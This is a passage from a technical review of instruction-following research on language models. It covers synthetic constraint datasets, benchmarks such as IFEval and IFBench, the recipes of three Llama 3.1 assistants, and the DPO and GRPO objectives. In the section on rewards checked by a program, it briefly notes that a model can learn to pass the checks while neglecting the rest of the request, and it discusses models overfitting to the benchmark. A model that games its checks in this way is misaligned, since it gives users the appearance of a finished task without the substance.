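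### How much of the ability is already in the base model

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* uses task complexity to measure how much a base model contributes. Task complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or added weights, and its length is the amount of information needed to bring out the ability. Researchers can't compute the shortest length exactly, so they try many programs and report the length of the shortest one that works.

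Pretraining matters for following constraints. After training on 37,000 examples with constraints, the pretrained Olmo 3 7B reached a best IFEval score of 68.5 percent, while the same network started from random weights reached 26.6 percent. Low IFEval scores should be interpreted with caution, because a network with no pretraining can apparently meet about a quarter of the constraints.

The pretrained model needed about 25 million bits of information, or 3 megabytes, to reach its best score, and its score was still far below that with 100,000 bits. Adding more than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the finished assistant's score. The ability to meet constraints was therefore partly available in the base model, but bringing it out took far more information than a short prompt contains. Part of the difference could come from familiarity with the test, since the assistant's post-training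 included data built around IFEval's constraints.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that very shallow changes to a model recover only part of what post-training adds, and that they fall short especially in mathematics and factual accuracy. In the task complexity study, training only the last layer of the network, which turns its internal state into token probabilities, also gave poor results on IFEval. A general shift in probabilities may be enough for a model to start answering, but meeting a constraint requires a change that depends on the request.

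### Why the model can answer and still miss the word limit

The ranking test compares an answer with a reply to a different request, so it doesn't test whether the model prefers a 90-word summary to a 150-word summary of the same article. A base model could easily prefer the longer one. In the earlier example, summaries of the right article had 1.8 percent of the probability. Suppose that only a third of these, with 0.6 percent of the probability, were within a 100-word limit. After tuning multiplies the weight of all answers by 200, summaries have 72 percent of the probability, but those within the limit have only 24 percent, so the model still breaks the limit in two thirds of its summaries.

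Response tuning can't directly teach a model to keep to a length limit, because its training data never pairs a limit with an answer that meets it. The model learns the usual length of the training answers instead. LIMA's answers are mostly long, so training on them could make the model even more likely to write a summary that is too long. Training on poems or recipes has the same problem unless the instructions in those examples set length limits.

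*InstructReplay* shows how strongly such habits can affect whether a model follows constraints, although its models were already finished assistants. The researchers trained three of them on short factual answers, producing 60 versions. The versions whose answers shortened most also tended to lose most on IFEval, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between relative answer length and the change in score. The failures included constraints unrelated to length. On one prompt that required lowercase letters, the assistant SmolLM3 switched to a single-sentence answer like those in its new training data and also broke the lowercase constraint.

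Training can also cause the opposite imbalance. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 base model directly with rewards for meeting constraints, and it did well on IFEval and IFBench but poorly on other tests.

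## Training data written with many constraints

Requests with several constraints are rare in ordinary conversations, so developers use language models to write more of them. In studies from 2024, fine-tuning on about 1,500 to 14,000 such examples raised IFEval scores by as much as 16 points, though one model hardly improved. Gains were usually smaller on types of constraint missing from the training data. Much of the difficulty is in producing good answers to these requests, because even strong models often break the constraints.

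### How one request becomes a training example

Evol-Instruct, the oldest of these methods, rewrites requests to make them harder. *WizardLM* (2023) describes how ChatGPT rewrote each request in up to four rounds, using one of six operations chosen at random in each round. One operation adds a constraint, so "Summarize this news article" might become "Summarize this news article in at most 100 words". Four others ask for more depth, more specific terms, more reasoning steps or more complicated input, and the last writes a new, rarer request in the same field. ChatGPT also wrote the answers. The team started with Alpaca's 52,000 requests and collected 250,000.

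Evol-Instruct is known for making requests more difficult, but adding constraints is only one of the operations it chooses from at random. A request that goes through all four rounds has a 48 percent chance of never having that operation applied. The filters remove rewrites that add nothing new and short answers containing "sorry", but they don't check whether an answer meets its constraints, such as a 100-word limit on a summary.

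Conifer, a dataset by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), adds constraints in planned steps. GPT-4 struggled to write requests with many constraints in one go, so the team divided the work:

1. GPT-4 rewrites the request in at least three ways, for example as "What are the main events in this article?"
2. It lists possible constraints by category. Under "audience", it might list investors and schoolchildren.
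3. It adds these constraints at up to five levels of difficulty. Level 1 might ask for a summary for investors, and level 2 might also ask for a focus on interest rates.
4. It removes requests that lack necessary context or contain conflicting constraints, and answers the rest.

GPT-4 tended to add constraints on content, so the team had it add format and number constraints, such as a word limit, to 1,000 of the requests. They then combined the difficulty levels of each request into one conversation, starting with the easiest. Another 3,304 conversations contain feedback. In some, GPT-4 explains how its answer meets the format and number constraints. In others, GPT-4 lists the constraints that a flawed answer broke, and a new answer follows.

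*From Complex to Simple* (He et al., 2024), a study of Llama-2-chat, used a strong model to correct a weaker one. The researchers added constraints of IFEval's types to 1,467 requests, usually three to five per request, and had Llama-2-chat 13B answer them. For example, a request might ask for at most 100 words, two bullet points and no mention of "crisis", and the model might write two bullet points that total 130 words and use "crisis" twice. IFEval's checking program finds the two failures. GPT-3.5 Turbo then shortens the text and, in a separate step, removes the forbidden word, changing as little else as possible. The final version becomes the training answer, and the earlier versions can serve as the worse answers in preference pairs.

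Another method changes one detail of a request so that the old answer no longer fits. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024) call it DeMoRecon in *Enhancing and Assessing Instruction-Following with Fine-Grained Instruction Variants*. GPT-4 splits a request into parts, changes one and reassembles the request. For example, "Summarize this article for investors in 100 words" might become "Summarize this article for schoolchildren in 100 words". The summary for investors is the better answer to the original request and the worse answer to the new one, so the same two summaries form a preference pair for each request. The team made 6,445 pairs this way from requests in the Evol-Instruct data.

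Constraint back-translation starts with an existing answer and adds constraints that it already meets, so no model has to write an answer under constraints. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, took 4,500 requests and answers from existing datasets. For example, if a summary has 340 words and three headings, a script counts the words and adds a length range that includes 340. Llama 3 70B Instruct lists other constraints, such as the three headings, and then checks them again. The team combined six to eight constraints at a time to make 13,500 examples, a dataset they call Crab. They used only answers longer than 300 words because these should meet a wider variety of constraints, so Crab can't include a limit of 100 words.

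### Results against a control

The table compares three of these methods with a control on the same starting model. The IFEval column gives the share of prompts for which the model met every constraint, and the FollowBench column gives the average hard satisfaction rate. Each cell shows the control's score followed by the score after training on the new data.

| Data | Starting model | Control | IFEval (%) | FollowBench (%) |
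|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conifer, 13,606 conversations | Mistral 7B base | ShareGPT data only | 43.4 → 50.8 | 42.9 → 44.9 |
| Conifer, 13,606 conversations | Llama 2 13B base | ShareGPT data only | 47.1 → 47.5 | 42.4 → 47.0 |
| Corrected answers, 1,467 examples | Llama-2-chat 13B | no further training | 29.9 → 46.2 | 42.0 → 42.4 |
| DeMoRecon, 6,445 pairs | six chat models, average | original requests only | 42.9 → 51.3 | 48.3 → 51.2 |

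Scores are comparable within a row but not always between rows, because He and colleagues used strict checking on IFEval while the other two teams used loose checking. The choice matters a lot for Llama-2-chat 13B, which scored 29.9 percent in He and colleagues' strict test and 48.1 percent in Yang and colleagues' loose one.

Conifer is the best controlled of the three, because Sun and colleagues trained both versions from the raw base model and gave both the same 53,000 ShareGPT conversations. By the rule of thumb for comparing two models, when scores are near 50 percent, a difference is clear only if it exceeds about 4 points on IFEval or 3.5 on FollowBench. Mistral's gain is clear only on IFEval, and Llama 2's only on FollowBench. The benefit is probably real, but where it will appear with a different base model is hard to predict.

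Evol-Instruct did worse in the same comparison. When Sun and colleagues added 143,000 of its examples to the ShareGPT data, Mistral's IFEval score rose only from 43.4 to 44.0, and its FollowBench score fell from 42.9 to 40.7. Conifer raised both scores with less than a tenth as many examples. In an earlier test in *WizardLM*, human judges gave a LLaMA 7B model trained on 70,000 Evol-Instruct examples a win rate 12.4 points above that of Vicuna, which was trained on 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. However, that test measured overall answer quality on the team's own 218 requests. On Vicuna's 80 requests, the difference was only 3.8 points.

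The order of difficulty in Conifer seems to matter less than the feedback. Mistral's IFEval score was 48.6 when Sun and colleagues shuffled the levels and 49.9 when they put the hardest requests first, neither clearly below the full dataset's 50.8. Without the feedback conversations, the score was 44.2, almost the same as with ShareGPT alone. Either type of feedback alone restored most of the gain. Training on explanations of how an answer meets or breaks its constraints may therefore help a model more than training on additional constrained requests. Each result comes from a single training run, so the evidence is only suggestive.

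The control for corrected answers is much weaker. He and colleagues also trained their models on 10,000 ShareGPT conversations, but they don't report a model trained on those conversations alone. Vicuna 13B, which was trained only on ShareGPT conversations, scores 42.3 percent on the same strict test. Much of Llama-2-chat's 16-point gain could therefore come from ShareGPT rather than the constraints.

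In DeMoRecon's control, fine-tuning the six chat models on the original requests and GPT-4's answers lowered their average IFEval score from 44.4 to 42.9, so more imitation of GPT-4 was not enough to improve it. But the control apparently used SFT alone, while the main models also had preference training. Yang and colleagues separated the effects of the changed requests and preference training for Llama-2-chat 7B on their own test. The model scored 56.3 percent after SFT on the original requests, 59.1 after SFT on the changed requests, and 60.3 with preference training added. The changed requests may help even without preference training, but with 680 test prompts a difference of 2.8 points could be chance.

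### Better requests or better answers

The study by He and colleagues comes closest to separating the effect of the requests from that of the answers. They trained Llama-2-chat on the same requests but with answers from different sources. The table gives the percentage of IFEval prompts for which a model met every constraint.

| Further training of Llama-2-chat | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 29.9 |
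| SFT on answers written directly by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.0 | 41.2 |
| SFT on Llama-2-chat's answers, corrected by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.8 | 46.2 |
| Corrected answers, with preference training | 42.9 | 48.2 |

The first step combines the effects of the new requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and the ShareGPT conversations. The next step changes only the answers and adds about 5 points at both sizes. Corrected answers met every constraint in 35.0 percent of cases, compared with 21.5 percent for answers GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote directly. On a Mistral 7B model, the difference was smaller (53.8 against 52.1 percent) and could easily be chance.

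Even after correction, nearly two thirds of the training answers still broke at least one constraint, so He and colleagues tried keeping only the 515 examples whose answers met all of them. With SFT alone, the 13B model scored 44.6 percent when trained on these examples, 39.0 percent when trained on 515 random ones and 46.2 percent when trained on all 1,467. With preference training as well, the scores were 48.6, 44.6 and 48.2 percent. A third of the data worked about as well as the whole set when its answers met every constraint.

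Part of the selected examples' 5.6-point advantage could also come from their closer match to IFEval, whose prompts have at most three constraints. Answers are more likely to meet every constraint when there are few of them, so selection favored requests with fewer constraints. In the selected set, 58 percent of requests had at most three, compared with 35 percent in the random set. A fairer comparison would select correct answers while keeping the number of constraints the same.

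DeMoRecon shows that training on answers that follow instructions more accurately doesn't always produce a better model. Yang and colleagues changed details in requests and collected two sets of answers from GPT-4. In one set, GPT-4 answered each changed request directly. In the other, it revised the answer to the original request only where the change required it. On their test, the direct answers followed the request 95.0 percent of the time and the revised ones 91.0 percent. Yet models trained on the revised answers scored slightly higher on average on IFEval, at 51.3 percent against 50.4 percent, and did about equally well on FollowBench. This may be because the revised answers differ from the originals in little except the changed detail, which makes it easier for the model to learn to link that detail to the request.

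Writing under constraints can also make the content worse. Qi and colleagues had Llama 3 70B Instruct answer 100 requests with and without their constraints, and used GPT-4o to grade the answers. The answers written under constraints got full marks for qualities such as coherence and engagement much less often. One contained placeholders such as "[database name]" and lacked detail. This loss of quality is the main argument for starting from an existing answer.

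The two approaches gave similar results on constraints. After SFT on Mistral 7B, Crab scored 51.6 percent on IFEval and 43.3 on FollowBench, while Conifer scored 50.8 and 44.9. After both models had preference training on the same general dataset, GPT-4 preferred Crab's answers to Conifer's in a length-corrected 60.6 percent of comparisons. This preference is consistent with Qi and colleagues' explanation, but the datasets also differ in their source requests and in the models that wrote the answers.

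### Constraints joined by order and condition

Several training recipes from 2026 use requests with many constraints for reinforcement learning, but the requests still come from familiar methods. For the reinforcement learning stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), a teacher model expanded hand-written, single-constraint requests into requests with two to six constraints.

In a complex request, some constraints may apply in sequence or only under certain conditions, instead of all at once. For example, a user might write, "Begin with a one-sentence headline, then summarize the article in at most 100 words. If it is about finance, add a table of figures; otherwise, list the people involved. Never use the word 'crisis'." *IF-CRITIC* (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to write training requests with sequences, conditions and combinations of the two. *LSRIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) also made the reward follow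 the same structure.

Their method, LsrIF, has GPT-4.1 choose constraints that suit a request and arrange them in a tree. Programs check constraints such as length, and a trained reward model checks those such as style. For constraints that all apply at once, the reward is the average of their scores. For a condition, only the branch that applies counts. For a sequence of $m$ steps, the reward is

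$$R_{\text{sequence}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda^{f_j} a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the score of step $j$, $f_j$ is the number of earlier steps that failed, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the credit for later steps.

Suppose the article is about finance, and the answer includes a 90-word summary and a table and avoids "crisis", but has no headline. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the sequence scores $(0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25$, because the missing headline halves the credit for the summary. The condition scores 1 because the table is included, and avoiding the forbidden word scores 1. The total reward is $(0.25 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.75$. A plain average over all five constraints would be 0.6, because the answer would lose credit for leaving out a list of people that the user didn't want.

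Ren and colleagues trained six models that could already follow instructions, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. IFEval scores rose by 2.4 to 25.2 points. Qwen3-8B, which started at 87.8 percent, gained the least. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct went from 73.8 to 81.5 percent on IFEval and from 53.8 to 58.4 on FollowBench.

Most of LsrIF's gain on IFEval doesn't depend on the logical structure. For a 7B Qwen model that had learned to reason from a larger model's answers, LsrIF raised the score from 61.7 to 71.5 percent. Training on ordinary lists of five constraints, with rewards averaged, raised it to 69.1. When Ren and colleagues kept the structured requests but averaged the rewards, the score was 67.6, so structured requests showed no advantage without a matching reward. ComplexBench would be a better test of the structure's effect because it includes sequences and conditions, while IFEval's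 constraints all apply together. LsrIF improved all six models on ComplexBench, by between 0.3 and 6.5 points, but Ren and colleagues don't report scores there for models trained on ordinary lists.

### Constraints missing from the training data

Training on IFEval's types of constraint gave He and colleagues' models little advantage on other types. FollowBench has almost entirely different constraints, and Llama-2-chat 13B's average there rose by only 0.4 points after SFT on the corrected answers. The model improved in the mixed category, where it met every constraint in 33 of 85 prompts, up from 22, but its score for style constraints fell from 84 to 74 percent. Combining several constraints may be a partly general skill, but practice with word limits and keywords doesn't seem to help a model write in a requested style, such as Shakespeare's.

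The gains also shrank as the number of constraints grew. He et al. wrote 200 requests, each with six or seven constraints of types found in the training data. Llama-2-chat 13B met all the constraints in 1 percent of these requests before training and 5 percent after SFT. Preference training raised this to 7.5 percent, about the same as OpenChat's 7.3 percent.

A dataset can also lack variety within a category. Crab did much worse than Conifer on FollowBench's style constraints. Qi and colleagues think this is because their method can only find styles present in the existing answers, which varied little in style. A developer could combine the methods and write requests for unusual styles separately.

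More recent studies find better transfer. In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built 31,088 requests in English and Chinese, with an average of 7.8 constraints each. They used real requests to work out which constraints users tend to attach to which tasks, so a request for a summary would get constraints people might plausibly want. They then trained two models on the same data. The table shows the percentage of prompts with every constraint met under strict checking.

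| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after SFT | IFBench before | IFBench after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 69.4 | 75.8 | 24.4 | 29.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 68.3 | 77.4 | 22.1 | 28.6 |

Hong and colleagues describe IFBench's constraints as substantially different from those in their training data, but the gains there were still about three quarters as large as on IFEval. Each gain is near the limit of what IFBench's 300 prompts can detect, though the results for the two models agree. Using the same data for preference training and then RLVR raised the IFBench scores to 44.2 and 50.3 percent, so SFT evidently didn't capture all the benefit of these requests.

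*VerIF* (2025) reports a similar pattern for reinforcement learning on five broad types of constraint. Models also improved on most other types in IFEval, but they improved more on the types in the training data. Training can also transfer to a different form of request. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on single requests with a median of 19 criteria each. The model's score rose from 23.6 to 45.7 percent on a test of whether models keep following an earlier instruction during a conversation, although the training data contained no conversations.

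SFT on some constraints can also make a model worse at following others. Ren and colleagues' SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved on IFEval but fell from 46.5 to 34.5 percent on Collie, another test of constrained writing. SFT also lowered Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's Collie score from 36.3 to 30.5 percent. Reinforcement learning with LsrIF left both models slightly above their original Collie scores.

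A model may also learn to meet a constraint by copying it. In *UNSPECIFIC*, Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested constraints that a language model had derived from existing news articles. These constraints were often so detailed that another model could repeat them in its answer. GPT-5 Mini's articles met 89.7 percent of the constraints, but only 48.4 percent were still met after GPT-4.1 Mini shortened the articles to a quarter of their length. The drop overstates the problem because any summary loses details, but it suggests that many constraints had little influence on the main content.

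To fix this, Sharma and colleagues derive only constraints that two similar articles both meet. "Begin with high schoolers walking out of class across Alaska" then becomes "Begin with students taking part in a protest". More than half of these shared constraints were so general that a model met them without seeing them, so the team replaced those with harder ones. GPT-5 Mini met 78.2 percent of the final set. The team used the constraints for testing rather than training, but training data derived from answers could also contain constraints that a model can copy or would have met anyway, and such constraints give it little useful practice.

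### Effects on other abilities

General abilities declined only slightly in most of these studies. Adding Conifer to the ShareGPT data changed Mistral's average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning from 59.7 to 59.6 percent. Its score for truthful answers fell by 3 points, while its score in school mathematics rose by 2. Llama-2-chat 13B's average over four tests fell more after SFT on corrected answers, from 59.9 to 59.1, with a drop from 81.9 to 78.4 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. However, GPT-4's rating of its answers to general requests rose from 7.6 to 8.3 out of 10.

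Hong and colleagues found no large drops in general test scores even after their full training. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct went from 91.6 to 91.4 percent in school mathematics and from 55.9 to 56.0 on a knowledge test. Tülu 3 improved on all four general tests, including a rise from 6.3 to 7.1 on MT-Bench, but it had not yet had the preference training and reinforcement learning that its developers apply after SFT, so any further training might have produced some of that improvement.

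## Three assistants built on Llama 3.1

In 2024 three developers released assistants trained from the same Llama 3.1 base models. Meta released Llama 3.1 Instruct in July, Nous Research released Hermes 3 in August, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Tülu 3 in November. The 8B version of Tülu 3 matched Meta's assistant on IFEval, helped by training on about 30,000 examples built from the types of constraints in that test. Those examples made no measurable difference on a second test with different constraints.

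All three models are now out of date. Nous Research, for instance, has since released Hermes 4 (*Hermes 4 Technical Report*, 2025). The comparison is still useful because Ai2 published its data and tested the effect of leaving parts of it out.

### The three recipes

| | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Hermes 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT data | total undisclosed | about 390 million tokens | 939,344 examples |
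| Main source of answers | earlier versions of Llama 3 | other language models | GPT-4o, other models and people |
| Preference training | DPO in six rounds, judged mainly by people | DPO for the 8B model only | DPO on 271,409 pairs (8B) or 334,302 (70B), judged mainly by GPT-4o |
| RLVR | none described | none described | about 30,000 prompts |
| Training aimed at constraints | conversations under detailed standing instructions | no separate dataset described | data built from IFEval's types at every stage |

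In each of Meta's rounds, annotators compared answers from two models and sometimes edited the better one. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained a reward model on these comparisons, generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and used the highest-scoring answer for SFT. Meta favored difficult prompts, which it identified partly by having a model count the intentions in each one.

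Meta's clearest work on constraints dealt with system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Annotators wrote their own system prompts, mostly about length, format, tone and persona, and checked whether the model kept following them as the conversation went on. In one example, the model has to plan meals for a family of seven two or three days at a time, reuse leftovers on the second day, and provide a grocery list only after the user approves the plan. Meta used the annotators' judgements to train its reward model and in SFT and DPO.

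Hermes 3 had a much simpler recipe. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) lists general instructions as 61 percent of the training tokens, with smaller shares for subjects such as mathematics, role-play and programming. Nous Research's *Freedom at the Frontier: Hermes 3* describes the answers as mostly synthetic. The team removed refusals and gave priority to conversations written by the strongest models. For some subjects, it also generated requests with methods inspired by Evol-Instruct, which sometimes adds constraints. DPO raised the 8B model's IFEval score only from 66.2 to 66.7 and did almost nothing for the larger models, so the team released those after SFT alone.

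The 70B version of Hermes 3 could have scored higher on IFEval. Its score rose with each pass through the training data, from 76.5 to 78.9, 81.3 and 86.6. But the fourth pass lowered its results on reasoning and conversation, and Teknium and colleagues released the model from the third. By contrast, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that extra passes usually lowered IFEval scores. Its models had already been trained as assistants and were learning narrow tasks, while Hermes 3 started from a raw base model and used broad data.

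### How Ai2 made its constraint data

Lambert and colleagues wrote 33 sample instructions by hand, one or two for each of the 25 constraint types in IFEval. GPT-4o then wrote new instructions, each based on one sample and a persona, which is a short description of a person. For a machine learning researcher and a sample about paragraphs, GPT-4o might ask for an explanation of neural networks in exactly three paragraphs. GPT-4o also wrote the answers.

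The instructions covered a wide range of subjects because they drew on about 250,000 personas, but the constraint types stayed the same. There were 29,980 examples in total, or about 1,200 for each constraint type if they were spread evenly.

For preference training, the team turned part of this dataset into 19,890 pairs of answers. GPT-4o relaxed one constraint in a request and answered the new version, and the team used that answer as the worse one for the original request. For example, if a 100-word limit became 200, a 180-word answer would meet the new limit but break the original one.

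More pairs came from two other sets, one with 65,530 ordinary requests that had IFEval's constraints attached and one with 10,792 requests from real users that already contained constraints. Together, the three sets made up 35 percent of the preference data for the 8B model. The 70B model's data did not include the persona pairs, and the other two sets made up 23 percent of it.

For most of the preference data, GPT-4o rated four answers to each prompt on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and the answer with the highest average rating became the preferred one. This method often selected an answer that broke a constraint in the prompt, perhaps because all four did. When Lambert and colleagues used a program to check more than 66,000 preferred answers to prompts with added constraints, only about 26,000 passed.

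Removing the failed answers helped surprisingly little. Adding the 26,000 verified pairs to the preference data raised the 8B model's IFEval score by only about one point, while adding the persona pairs raised it noticeably. Using both kinds of pairs gave the highest IFEval score but a slightly lower average across all tests, so the team kept the persona pairs and the unverified set. The persona pairs may have worked better because GPT-4o wrote each worse answer to miss a particular constraint, whereas the two answers in a verified pair could differ in many ways unrelated to constraints.

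### Scores on familiar and new constraints

Ai2 wrote a second test, IFEval-OOD (for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data), and didn't look at its scores while developing Tülu 3. It has 52 constraints that are not in IFEval, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, putting a keyword in a particular sentence, or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Most are attached to requests from real users, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. The test probably has 284 prompts, because all the published scores correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 284.

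The table gives the percentage of prompts for which each assistant met every constraint.

| Assistant | IFEval, 8B | New constraints, 8B | IFEval, 70B | New constraints, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 80.6 | 26.1 | 88.0 | 34.5 |
| Hermes 3 | 62.3 | 19.4 | 76.0 | 24.6 |
| Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 24.3 | 83.2 | 27.8 |

The IFEval score for Hermes 3 8B is less certain than the others. It comes from Teknium and colleagues, who used strict scoring, while all the other scores come from Lambert and colleagues, who used loose scoring. The two teams report similar scores for Meta's 8B assistant, 80.2 and 80.6. But for Hermes 3 70B, Teknium and colleagues report a strict score of 81.2, and Lambert and colleagues report a loose score of 76.0. A loose score can't be lower than a strict one for the same answers counted in the same way, so the teams must have used different settings or ways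 of counting. This difference can't easily explain the 18-point gap between Hermes 3 and Llama at 8B, but it makes the gap's exact size uncertain.

At 8B, Tülu 3 leads Llama by 1.8 points on IFEval and trails it by 1.8 on the new constraints, where the difference is probably just five prompts. Either difference could be chance, because a clear one would have to exceed about 3 points on IFEval and 5 on the new constraints. The two models are therefore about equally good on both tests. Hermes 3 is last on both, but its gap to Llama shrinks from about 18 points on IFEval to 7 on the new constraints, and its gap to Tülu 3 from about 20 to 5.

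The three models rank in the same order at 70B. Llama leads Tülu 3 by 4.8 points on IFEval and 6.7 on the new constraints, and both gaps are probably real. Tülu 3 has a clear lead of 7.2 points over Hermes 3 on IFEval, but its lead on the new constraints is only 3.2 points, which could be chance. So although Tülu 3's training included thousands of prompts with IFEval's constraints, it has no clear advantage on unfamiliar ones over a model trained by SFT alone.

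The three assistants rank in yet another order on general answer quality. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an LLM judge, Tülu 3 70B won 49.8 percent of comparisons, Meta's Llama 33.4 percent and Hermes 3 28.4 percent. Tülu 3 leads Llama by 16 points here but scores below it on both tests of constraints.

### What each part of the training contributed

Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8B model without parts of its SFT data and also tested it after each stage.

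| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | New constraints |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on all data | 72.8 | 17.6 |
| SFT without persona data | 53.6 | 18.0 |
| SFT without real users' conversations (WildChat) | 70.1 | 20.8 |
| SFT without safety data | 71.0 | 17.6 |
| SFT without mathematics data | 70.6 | 18.3 |
| SFT on all data, then DPO | 81.1 | 23.9 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 82.4 | 24.3 |

The persona data raised the IFEval score by 19 points, or about a third, probably through its constraint examples, but produced no detectable gain on the new constraints. A gain of a third on those would have raised the score from 18.0 to about 24, which a test of this size should detect. The test could have missed a gain of up to 4 points.

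DPO's gains carried over to new constraints much better. It added 8.3 points on IFEval and 6.3 on the new constraints, both larger than chance would easily explain. Pyatkin and colleagues measured a similar rise on IFBench, from 20.7 to 25.5. This may be because GPT-4o rated how well answers followed all kinds of requests, including real users' constraints, not just IFEval's 25 types. That explanation is a guess, since no one has repeated the test without those requests.

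RLVR added 1.3 and 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The 70B model's scores barely changed after SFT, rising from 82.1 to 83.2 on IFEval and from 26.8 to 27.8 on the new constraints.

Researchers still train on the persona examples. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used them to fine-tune Meta's finished 8B assistant, which then averaged 62.7 percent on strict IFEval over three runs, well below the roughly 80 percent in the 2024 reports. The settings differ, so the gap doesn't prove that the examples did harm, but data that help a raw base model may do little for a finished assistant.

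### Learning the test's constraints

A model can meet many of IFEval's constraints by learning a separate habit for each. It only has to make one kind of token less likely to avoid commas, or avoid capitals to write in lowercase. With around 1,200 examples of each type of constraint, SFT can link each familiar instruction to its habit. The loss falls whether the model learns 25 habits or a general skill of working out what a constraint requires and keeping track of it while writing.

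Suppose a user wants a news summary of at most 100 words that never uses the word "crisis". Both constraints belong to IFEval's 25 types, so a model trained on the persona data has practiced them. If the user instead wants an emoji after every sentence and the word "bank" in the third sentence, nothing the model learned from practicing those 25 types is enough to meet the request.

The model practiced the same types of constraint as the test but on different requests, which differs from memorizing the test. Lambert and colleagues searched their training prompts for long overlaps with test prompts and removed datasets or examples where they found too many. The habits a model learns can even depend on the particular numbers in its training constraints. In later reinforcement learning on a Tülu 3 checkpoint, Pyatkin and colleagues got lower IFEval scores when those numbers didn't overlap with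 the ones in the test.

Developers can also fit a model to IFEval through the checkpoints and training methods they choose. Ai2 picked its final 8B checkpoint partly by its IFEval score, and Nous Research considered IFEval when choosing between training passes. Meta reports that DPO beat another algorithm, especially on tests like IFEval.

Lambert and colleagues conclude that models generally overfit to IFEval, because all of them score far lower on the new constraints. As with IFBench, the drop alone is weak evidence of overfitting, since the new constraints may simply be harder. Hermes 3 70B keeps about 32 percent of its IFEval score on the new test and Tülu 3 70B about 33 percent, although Nous Research describes no training data for Hermes 3 built from IFEval's constraint types. The experiment without persona data is much stronger evidence, but it covers only Tülu 3.

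### What Meta has not disclosed

Meta's report divides its data into broad categories but doesn't give the total number of SFT examples or human comparisons. Precise instruction following falls under "General English", which makes up 53 percent of the SFT data and 82 percent of the comparisons. The report doesn't say how much of that category contains constraints, or whether any of it resembles IFEval.

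Llama's lead at 70B therefore has several possible causes, including human judgements, six rounds of training, the work on system prompts and the quantity of data. The lead could also come from training on constraints similar to the new ones. Meta is unlikely to have trained on the prompts in IFEval-OOD, which Ai2 wrote for its own report, but Llama's training may have included constraints that Tülu 3's did not. The scores therefore can't show that Meta's methods teach a more general skill. The same doubt applies to Hermes 3, because Nous Research gives token counts by category but, like Meta, had not released its training data when Ai2 made the comparison.

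## Preference pairs against rewards checked by a program

When a program can check whether an answer meets the constraints, a developer can use the results to choose preference pairs for DPO or to give rewards in reinforcement learning (RLVR). Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 8B checkpoints on the same prompts both ways, and the models trained with rewards scored 9 to 10 points higher on IFEval. The difference on IFBench was small enough to be due to chance. However, a model trained with rewards from a program can learn to pass the checks and neglect the rest of the request.

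### The objectives of RLHF, DPO and GRPO

In RLHF, a reward model $R$ scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers fit it to pairs of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ by minimizing

$$L_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the reward model puts the probability of the judge's choice at 88 percent. Reinforcement learning then looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximize the assistant's reward on its own new answers, minus a penalty:

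$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the assistant's probabilities, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives those of a frozen copy saved before this stage. KL measures how much the two differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

The DPO loss follows from the same objective. As Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, explain, the assistant that maximizes this objective for a given reward satisfies

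$$R(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the assistant itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta h_c - \beta h_r)\big]$$

Here $h_c$ is the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the chosen answer, and $h_r$ is the same for the rejected one.

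GRPO goes back to scoring new answers. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$. In the form that *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives, each token $t$ of answer $i$ contributes the term

$$m_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big), \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

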